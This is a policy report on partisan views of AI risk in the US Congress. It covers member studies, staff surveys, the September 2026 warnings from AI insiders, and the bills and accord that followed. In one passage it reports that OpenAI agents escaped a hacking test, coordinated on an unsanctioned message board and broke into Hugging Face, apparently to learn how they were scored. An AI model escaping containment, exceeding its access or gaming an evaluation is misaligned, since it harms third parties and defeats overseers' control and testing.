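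Roe wrote that "roughly 20" members took AGI seriously and listed 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. The parties are not evenly split when those members are grouped by what they fear.

| Roe's description | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at least to some degree, about AI's dangers | Sanders, Blumenthal, Foster, Murphy, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | Hawley, Moran, Rounds, Crenshaw |
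| Concerned mostly or only about losing a race with China | Slotkin | Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts |

Some of these labels are based on thin evidence. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is included because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone. Roe admitted that Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, had said very little on the subject. Burlison is quoted calling AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, but many people believe that without expecting AGI.

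Other members fit more than one label. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", which is gloomier than some remarks from members whom Roe considered worried about safety. But Westerman added that the discovery could not be undone and that the question was who would win. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, often talks about China, but he also wants investment in ways to oversee and control AI systems that do AI research. His concern is close to what safety researchers call loss of control.

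Roe argued that people who know more about the technology tend to fear it more. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. He has become more worried over the past five years because he sees an analogy between how AI algorithms develop and evolution, which produced many deceptive strategies in living things. Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. All three are Democrats, so technical training may partly explain why the most worried members tend to be Democrats, but three people are too few to tell.

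The scoring method has weaknesses too. A reader asked how Roe had calibrated it, since language models are often unreliable at numerical ratings. Roe replied that the script averaged GPT-4o's likely scores, weighted by probability, instead of using only the most likely one. If the likely scores were 30 and 90, the member got something in between. This reduces random error, but it would not correct a consistent misreading of, say, religious language about technology. Roe checked every quote in the post and a sample of the scores, and found few errors in the quotes but still called the scores noisy.

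Roe also noticed that members at both ideological extremes seemed more worried than moderates. A commenter on Roe's post thought this might be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates and few members of any kind worry about extinction. The dots for unworried members are so crowded at the bottom of the graph that it is hard to see how much denser they are at the two ends. Higher up there are fewer dots, so the gap in the middle stands out. Roe agreed that this was possible but still suspected that the pattern was real.

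A newer count is much higher. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, built on Roe's work and graded the members of the next Congress on their statements about catastrophic risk. In November, 42 senators and 120 House members had an A or a B, the grades for taking the risk seriously. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was then challenging Schumer for the Democratic leadership, received an A for statements such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Schumer received a B. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator but fewer of the House members.

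Roe's count of about 20 members and Amram's count of 162 ten months later aren't directly comparable. Roe looked for members who took AGI seriously, whereas Amram counted any member who had spoken seriously about catastrophe, a lower bar. Amram's count also includes newly elected members and comes after the alarm of September 2026. Concern probably did rise, but the two studies can't show by how much.

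### Why both findings can be true

A member's view of AI's future does not determine their view of regulation, which is why Mathur found a wide party gap and Roe found almost none on AGI. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has said that the finish line of the AI race may be AGI. Someone who believes that may want fewer rules so that America gets there before China, while someone who thinks AGI is hype may want strict rules for chatbots that talk to children. Mathur's method would probably class the first person as positive and the second as critical, although the first expects far more from AI.

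The findings also overlap, since Roe's most worried members were mostly Democrats, as Mathur's results would suggest. The parties disagree less about whether AI will become extremely powerful than about how to respond and whether China or the technology itself is the greater threat. This is a problem for advocates who hope that convincing Republicans of AI's power will be enough to win their support for safety rules, because some of the Republicans on Roe's list are already convinced and want to win the AI race.

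An older survey found a similar pattern among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about AI's risks and benefits between 2025 and 2050. Across both parties, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

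The parties were further apart on policy. Democrats were more supportive of most of the proposals, including rules to ensure AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and audits of AI used in hiring. But the gap on the basic question of whether the government should regulate AI narrowed from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, as agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

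These officials did not serve in Congress. The survey also can't show whether Republican support for regulation lasted after national leaders took sides, because its second round took place before Biden's order on AI and Trump's promise to repeal it. The results do show that the parties can differ on policy without disagreeing much about what AI will do. About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so some of their answers may have been easy to change.

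### What aides think

Surveys of congressional staff avoid some of the problems with public statements, because anonymous aides have less reason to say what voters want to hear. The most direct questions come from Capitol Pulse, a survey run by CNCT. HillFaith, a Christian group that serves congressional aides, publishes write-ups of the results.

According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 77% of Republican aides and 96% of Democratic aides said that government should be primarily responsible for regulating AI. The rest chose private industry. The result fits Mathur's finding that Republicans favour light-touch regulation over none. It does not show that aides agree on what the government should do, because a Republican who wants a single narrow federal law and a Democrat who wants a licensing agency could both choose "government".

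Capitol Pulse also asked which level of government should regulate AI. HillFaith reported that 57% of aides wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between Republicans (57.5%) and Democrats (57%). Another 37% wanted only federal regulation, the approach Trump was promoting, while 3% wanted only state rules and 3% preferred presidential orders.

HillFaith's articles do not give the number of respondents, field dates or margin of error for either question. The second result was public by 3 February 2026, when the Institute for Family Studies summarised it in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), also without a sample size.

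Other surveys give an idea of how many aides usually respond. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) had 118 respondents, 58 Democrats and 60 Republicans, all in senior jobs. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) is based on a survey finished by 138 of the more than 2,700 senior staff invited, a response rate of 5%. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* received 441 replies from 8,485 people in 2017, also a response rate of about 5%, and had a margin of error of 4.5 points.

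If Capitol Pulse, like Punchbowl, heard from 60 aides in each party, and they were a random sample, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about 18 points. The 19-point gap on whether government should come first would then be larger than chance would easily produce, but the near-identical answers on state and federal rules would be much weaker evidence that the parties agree. HillFaith also highlights the 77% of Republican women who wanted the federal-state mix. Punchbowl's sample had only about 20 Republican women, so the margin on that figure is roughly 18 points either way. Aides who choose to answer are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

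HillFaith's published figures also seem inconsistent. It reports that 86% of aides overall put government first, but gives 88% for those over 30 and 94% for younger ones. The overall figure should fall between the two. One possible explanation is that more Democrats than Republicans answered, but HillFaith took a simple average of the two parties' results.

Democratic and Republican aides split in a less familiar way on a later Capitol Pulse question about the government owning stakes in AI companies. HillFaith reported that 67% of Democratic aides were strongly opposed, compared with 30% of Republican aides. In total, 46% of Republican aides and 28% of Democratic aides were strongly or somewhat in favour. Republicans may have been more comfortable with the idea because the federal government already held stakes in semiconductor and steel companies under Trump. Aides' views on the government's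 role in AI seem to depend partly on who is running the government.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior aides about their bosses' views instead of their own. Among Democratic staff, 71% said their member thought it important for Congress to prioritise legislation on AI's risks, compared with 55% of Republican staff. The survey dates from May 2024 at the latest, when the parties were still working together. Even then, 22% of Republican staff said their member considered such legislation unimportant, compared with 7% of Democratic staff. Only 13% of all respondents expected Congress to regulate AI that year.

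Staff forecasts are a poor guide to what staff want. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), 38% of Republican and 11% of Democratic senior staff thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. Republicans may have been more hopeful, better informed about their leaders' plans, or both. The review's forecasts weren't always good either. In November 2025, 90% of senior staff expected Republicans to keep the Senate.

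### Statements, votes and private beliefs

Where members speak affects how partisan they sound. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (Simas, 2025) used about 5 million tweets, 2.5 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters from members of Congress between 2009 and 2022, and found that their language became more partisan and negative as they used social media more. Kelsey Shoub of UMass Amherst compared what members of the 2019–2020 Congress said in different places and found that their language was most polarising on social media and least polarising in newsletters and short floor speeches.

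Shoub could easily tell Democrats from Republicans on every platform, so social media alone probably doesn't explain the party gap in Mathur's database. But where members stood within their own party shifted with the medium. This makes it harder to separate critical Democrats from mixed ones, or to tell whether a Republican is worried about AI or only about China. Min's remark at a roundtable, for example, pointed to one of Mathur's categories and his written statement to another.

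Votes are better evidence of what members will do, but there have been few on AI. Mathur notes that the Senate rejected the state-law moratorium by 99 to 1 and the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2. Neither vote split along party lines. However, leaders often keep divisive bills off the floor, and nearly unanimous votes can conceal reluctance. Mathur thought the moratorium had attracted so much criticism by the time it reached the Senate that Republicans there had almost no choice but to reject it.

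A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in politics warned against reading public concern as a promise to act. Every bill has flaws, so a member can express alarm about a danger and still find a reason to vote against each bill that addresses it. Conversely, a Republican who is privately worried may keep quiet because Trump has called such fears a hoax, and would then be among the members for whom Claude found no substantial quotes. Neither Roe nor Mathur could distinguish that member from one who had never thought about the subject.

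These studies also don't establish how much Congress has polarised, because none of them measured it the same way at two different times. Some of the gap predates Trump's return to office. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) described an analysis of 28 hearings that found stark differences in how Republicans and Democrats talked about AI. Hawley and Blumenthal published their joint framework that same year. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies and welcomed Congress's move that year away from the idea of a new AI agency. Amram plans to update the grades weekly, which could provide the first continuous record of how members' statements change if the grading standards stay the same.

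## What did the warnings of September 2026 change in Congress?

None of the studies of Congress measured opinion the same way twice, but the autumn of 2026 offers a rougher test of whether lawmakers change their views. In July AI agents broke into another company's systems, and in September people who build AI warned in public that it could kill everyone. Members could become more worried without changing what they wanted Congress to do or bringing a bill to a vote. Concern rose fast, mainly among Democrats, but the leaders who controlled the agenda hardly changed their positions, and Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December. The most concrete new demands on AI companies came from the White House.

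### From the Hugging Face break-in to the insiders' warnings

In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers. Anthropic has reported a similar scare, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

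House Democrats had asked in August for a hearing with AI executives, but the wider alarm on Capitol Hill began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Several current employees backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks thought it could happen in the next few years.

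On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

Nearly two months passed between the break-in and the alarm, which suggests that the insiders moved Congress more than the incident did. But members had been away on their summer recess, and the warnings might have had less effect without a real attack to point to. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. OpenAI was also lobbying, and on 9 September it emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse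 reported. Some of what members did that week may have been a response to the company's request as much as to a former employee's fears.

### Who became more worried

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On 14 September, when members returned to Washington, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure.

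Sanders planned a closed briefing that week for members of both parties. According to LaCasse, the speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The emphasis was on people outside the AI companies, whereas most of Congress's earlier sessions on AI had featured company executives.

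It is hard to say how many Republicans were newly worried. Hawley and Moran had talked about AI's dangers well before September, and both were on the list of concerned members that Roe published in January. Luna was not on that list, and neither were John Kennedy of Louisiana or Thom Tillis of North Carolina, two Republican senators who spoke up in September. These three may have been newly worried, but Roe's search could have missed their earlier statements.

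Some Democrats were unmoved. A ranking member of a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject when the new panel could do it for them.

Senate Republicans met for a policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. A private lunch is a better guide to what members think is urgent than a post on X, because members at the lunch don't have to appear concerned to voters.

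The same day, an event in Washington called the Pro-Human AI Assembly featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, the populist former adviser to Trump. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and Obernolte's partner on the July frontier bill, also spoke. She argued for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security agencies. The presence of Bannon and Sanders on one programme shows that people who disagree about most things can share alarm about AI. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because Bannon holds no office and the two members Roll Call named as speakers both sit on the Democratic side.

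### What leaders said they wanted

Trump responded on 14 September with posts on his social media site, Truth Social. In the post where he called an AI takeover a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Elsewhere he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

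Hacking is already a crime, and prosecutors do not need a new AI law to charge people who commit it. But criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and it was not written for attacks that no human ordered. Members who wanted mandatory tests or a kill switch were asking for safeguards that would work before the damage occurred.

Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to avoid panic, talk to the executives and treat AI as Congress had treated earlier technologies. Two days later he said the companies could police themselves. They "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said, and should slow down if they wanted to.

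Johnson's argument is stronger against a pause than against testing requirements, which might not slow development much. It also does not address Coxon's point that the companies are racing one another. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, whatever its executives prefer.

Thune neither dismissed the warnings nor promised a vote. He was working on a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He called it the "right approach" but was not sure it would get "any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote. Cruz said his Commerce Committee was working hard on a possible markup and that the question was whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's ranking member, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed light-touch regulation and wanted independent testing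 of AI models.

LaCasse reports that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Both accounts can be right if the alarm revived an old project. OpenAI was the most enthusiastic supporter of the talks. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, safety groups and other Democrats feared the result would let the industry police itself. If they were right, the Senate bill was fairly close to Johnson's position.

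Tillis openly disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. But he still wanted the industry to go first, with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and impose consequences on companies that broke the rules. Congress could then write some of the results into law. Tillis was about to retire, so he risked less by contradicting the president than a colleague facing a Republican primary would have.

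Hawley pressed for legislation without contradicting Trump. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The warnings gave him and Blumenthal a reason to demand a vote on their existing bill, under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in their letter, directly opposing the approach that Johnson and Tillis favoured.

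Jeffries said lawmakers needed to act urgently and promised to make AI a priority for Democrats. His party disagreed on what to do. Sanders proposed a pause and a ban on superintelligence, while others wanted tougher safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described members as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Most of the September statements repeated what the same people had already been saying, but more urgently or more dismissively.

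### What Congress did before the recess

When the warnings came, the House had only four working days left before the election. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader debate on AI.

The main attempt to legislate came in the Senate on 16 September, when Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require companies to have a kill switch. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual debate, but a single objection blocks it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the request failed. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, had objected.

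Kennedy had deliberately chosen a modest proposal, in which the companies, not the government, would have controlled the switch. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the proposal seemed the only achievable idea in the near term, because an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them.

Paul said the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it first. His objection is poor evidence of what most Republicans thought about the danger, because a senator who was frightened of AI could also have objected to skipping the normal process for a technology that affects the whole economy. Kennedy's own assessment is more useful because he wanted Congress to act. In Fox News'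 *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything about AI.

Hawley used the power to investigate, which did not depend on party leaders. He wrote to Altman about plans for a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee to investigate OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called OpenAI's test, and its reported failure to contain the damage, "reckless". An investigation can reveal facts and embarrass a company, but it does not impose new duties on it.

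In the House, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest and no formal power over legislation. This one aimed to start work on a national framework for AI, according to Solender, but it was also meant to give small companies a bigger say in the rules. It appeared a week after the warnings, but that timing does not show that its founders were worried about extinction.

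Solender argued that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. His examples were the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the attack on the Capitol and during the COVID pandemic. The House approved the infrastructure law ten months after the attack, and the other two took longer. Congress's failure to pass an AI law within days of Coxon's post is therefore weak evidence that the warnings had no effect.

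Many Democrats were already talking about AI as an issue for 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said it should be among the party's top priorities in the next Congress. A party that expects to win a majority has some reason to wait, because it can then write the law on its own terms. Republicans controlled the calendar in September, but Democrats may also have been in little hurry to settle for a Republican bill.

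### The White House meeting

Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. The meeting took place on 29 September, after House members had left to campaign. Johnson, Vance and Bessent attended. Earlier that day, Trump had promised to "never stifle" a technology he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

The meeting nevertheless produced a voluntary accord, which Trump signed with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump,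 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentioned protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, the problem that the Hugging Face attack had exposed.

The accord is not law, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei sounded less satisfied, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion.

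Even so, Trump had moved a little, though he conceded nothing to the people who feared extinction. Two weeks earlier he had written that a strong president was all the control AI needed, and now he had signed on to outside audits. The signatories also wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This was close to Tillis's proposal that industry write the rules first and Congress adopt some of them later.

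He also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change could cause confusion in Congress, because Sanders and others want to ban superintelligence and the administration now uses almost the same word for AI in general.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of four people to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (ANI, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. But Hashim and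 colleagues also wrote that a Democratic bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies have less freedom to refuse a review than Trump's June order suggests.

Republicans in Congress can cite the accord to argue that the president has dealt with the problem and no law is needed. Or they can propose writing the accord into law, as Hawley was already suggesting for the government's informal tests, and present this as support for Trump.

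### After the midterms

In the first days of December 2026, Democrats released two new frontier AI proposals and revised a third. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate, and Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act. All three came during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, when departing members can still vote.

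Hashim and colleagues at the AI newsletter Transformer called the first two the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Democrats' proposals have therefore become more ambitious since the summer.

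The bills have become stronger but, for now, less bipartisan, which suggests that the warnings have not brought the parties together. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals, whereas three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. Some of the lost support could return as negotiations continue. Because this Congress ends in early January, all three proposals are in practice starting points for negotiations in the next one.

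At a series of hearings that week, angry members of both parties questioned Huang about a different danger, asking whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of any diversion. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused him of "very willful blindness", and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged his account of how he had counted the chips. The Senate Banking Committee will question Lutnick on 17 December. Competition with China was a common concern in Congress long before September, and it can still attract attention there more easily than the risk of losing control of AI.

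Slotkin, a Democrat, is the clearest case of a senator whose stated position changed in 2026. In January, Roe placed her among the members whose concern about AI was mostly or entirely about losing a race with China. Newsweek reported that she called for a pause after the election. Roe's labels sometimes rested on little evidence, and Slotkin has not abandoned her old concern, since she still wants to keep advanced chips from rivals. But members who worry only about the race tend to oppose a pause.

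Even people who take the danger seriously raise practical objections to a pause. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether the government had any legal mechanism to order an industry-wide pause. Amodei said he would be open to a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought this unlikely. He preferred to control the pace of development in democracies through strong regulation and to slow China down with tighter limits on chip exports.

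Slotkin also wants a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. The atomic energy committee could send bills to both chambers, a power that joint committees usually lack. A similar panel could avoid the rivalry between committees that held back Obernolte's task force, but creating it would require existing committees to give up some of their authority.

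A House select committee would be easier to set up because it would not need the Senate's agreement. Lieu and Foster have been pushing for one with the power to compel testimony. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan AI select committee in September. Most people who spoke to Solender at the time thought the idea had wide support, though Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it.

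Moran, Whitesides and Beyer are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Like the Innovators Caucus, it cannot advance a bill, but it could still matter because it gives Republican members a way to take up the subject without endorsing a Democratic proposal. Moran was worried about AI long before September, so his role in the caucus does not show that the warnings changed his mind. His message has also stayed much the same. After the insiders' warnings, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" while Congress made careful policy, and in a recent article for Transformer he urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

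Sanders told CNN after the election that senators were "beginning to wake up". The next test of that will be whether they can agree on a bill Trump would sign. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Trump's veto could help. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he argued that the new Congress wants heavy-handed regulation but will have to settle for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Democrats who took the September warnings literally are unlikely to think such rules are enough. They will have to decide whether to accept them anyway or hold out for a stronger law and look for the Republican votes to override a veto.

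## How do conservatives in Congress answer the case for AI safety?

Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto, and Republicans who resist AI safety rules have several different reasons. *The right's looming war over AI*, an article in the evangelical magazine WORLD, contrasts two events in Washington on 4 September 2025. At a gathering of technology executives, Altman thanked Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president". Earlier that day, Hawley had told the National Conservatism Conference that AI threatened ordinary people's liberty.

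Conservative answers fall roughly into five groups: a preference for growth and small government, rivalry with China, national security, social conservatism, and distrust of both companies and the state. Many members draw on more than one. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator, wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products. He then said that since China wasn't slowing down, nobody needed to, and that companies should focus their engineering on safety. According to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, a position compatible with all five kinds of answer.

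### Growth and limited government

Supporters of this position argue that lawmakers can know little in advance about how AI will develop. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said at a September 2025 hearing that even technical experts cannot predict where AI will be tomorrow (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). They also argue that a rule written now would suit today's products and favour large companies that can afford to comply over newcomers that cannot. Fong told NOTUS that more regulation now "will stifle innovation" and keep the country from getting AI's benefits. Troy Downing of Montana wants "a more permissive environment".

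Cruz also argues from the history of the internet, in remarks at two AI summits summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*. President Bill Clinton chose light-touch regulation for the early internet, while Europe, according to Cruz, required approval in advance. He said the American and European Union economies were virtually the same size in 1993, and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. But Cruz attributed the gap to both technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, so light regulation can explain only part of it. The early internet also differs from AI in that its builders were not warning that it might kill everyone.

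Cruz's main proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which he described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. A company could identify a federal regulation that obstructs its use of AI and ask for it to be waived or changed. The government could grant the request for two years under a written contract that makes the company responsible for reducing risks to health or consumers. Cruz says this is not a free pass, because "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI".

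Lee focuses on permits for AI infrastructure. An opinion article on the subject in Deseret News (2026) proposed that Congress narrow the reviews that protect historic sites from federally approved projects. Agencies would consult only about properties that a project directly affects, and could not reopen settled questions at later stages. This kind of deregulation is compatible with AI safety rules, so a senator could support both faster permits for power lines and mandatory model tests.

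Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the harm. They work fairly well for faulty products, because a court can make the manufacturer pay and other manufacturers take note, but they work badly for an engineered epidemic. No company could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough, and a government that waited to learn from the first disaster might not get another chance.

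Conservatives who favour growth can answer that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, and that delay also harms people, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to find. This is a good objection to broad rules based on speculation, but it weakens as the evidence improves. That is one reason a real break-in by AI agents should matter more to these members than a forecast of extinction.

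Their reliance on existing law has a weakness. Hank Johnson, the Georgia Democrat and ranking member of the subcommittee, pointed out at Issa's hearing that much of the law protecting consumers is common law, which state judges have built case by case. Citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, he argued that a federal law overriding state AI rules would also wipe out common-law claims against AI companies unless Congress wrote an exception. Cruz lists negligence among the existing laws that judges already apply to AI, so if Johnson is right, a senator who trusts the courts to deal with AI needs to be careful about how much state law Congress overrides.

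### Rivalry with China

Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS that AI is "an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue". Cruz worries that AI will carry the values of whichever country leads in it, and that a Chinese victory would make it "a tool for global surveillance and control". Nancy Mace of South Carolina, quoted in *What Washington Says About AGI*, said that if America falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

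These premises imply that America should build quickly and reject a pause. Issa thinks the country has to innovate ten times faster than it regulates, because China is so good at copying. Many people who hold this view also support barring American companies from selling advanced chips to China, a restriction that small-government conservatives might otherwise dislike.

Not every conservative is persuaded. In the American Conservative article *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) described beating China as the "master rationale" that the White House and its allies had settled on after the September warnings.

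Safety advocates make three replies to the China argument. One is that no country benefits from a system nobody can control. The China argument assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to use it. If so, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and America would lose by stopping. But if the first country to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it, both countries would prefer that both stop, although each would still fear being the only one to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each country needs proof that the other has stopped too.

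A conservative can accept the case for AI safety and still oppose a pause by America alone, because a Chinese system outside human control would also endanger Americans. That danger is a much better argument for an agreement with China than for America stopping first.

Another reply is that America could slow China down and use part of the time it gains to work on safety. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and quick improvements to security at AI labs. According to Newsweek, he hopes this would delay China enough "that we can afford the pacing in democracies". Issa's premise that China mainly copies supports this argument, because protecting American work from theft may then do more for the American lead than a faster release schedule, and slower American progress would leave China less to copy. The weakness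 is enforcement, since in early December members of Congress were still asking Nvidia whether restricted chips had already reached China.

The third is a verified agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits on both sides and a way to check them. This is still only an idea, and members have reason to doubt it. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because software is easy to copy and hide, although the large data centres that train frontier models are hard to hide. Conservatives can also point out that Trump says Xi has promised not to hinder AI, and that Amodei himself thinks a global pause is unlikely.

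The China argument against testing is stronger when America's lead is smaller. Trump's June order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days. If America leads by a year, it can accept a month's delay to find out whether a model can be used to attack American networks, but a month is a large part of a two-month lead. Members who cite the race against every safety rule seldom say how large they think the lead is, or how much a particular rule would reduce it.

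### National security

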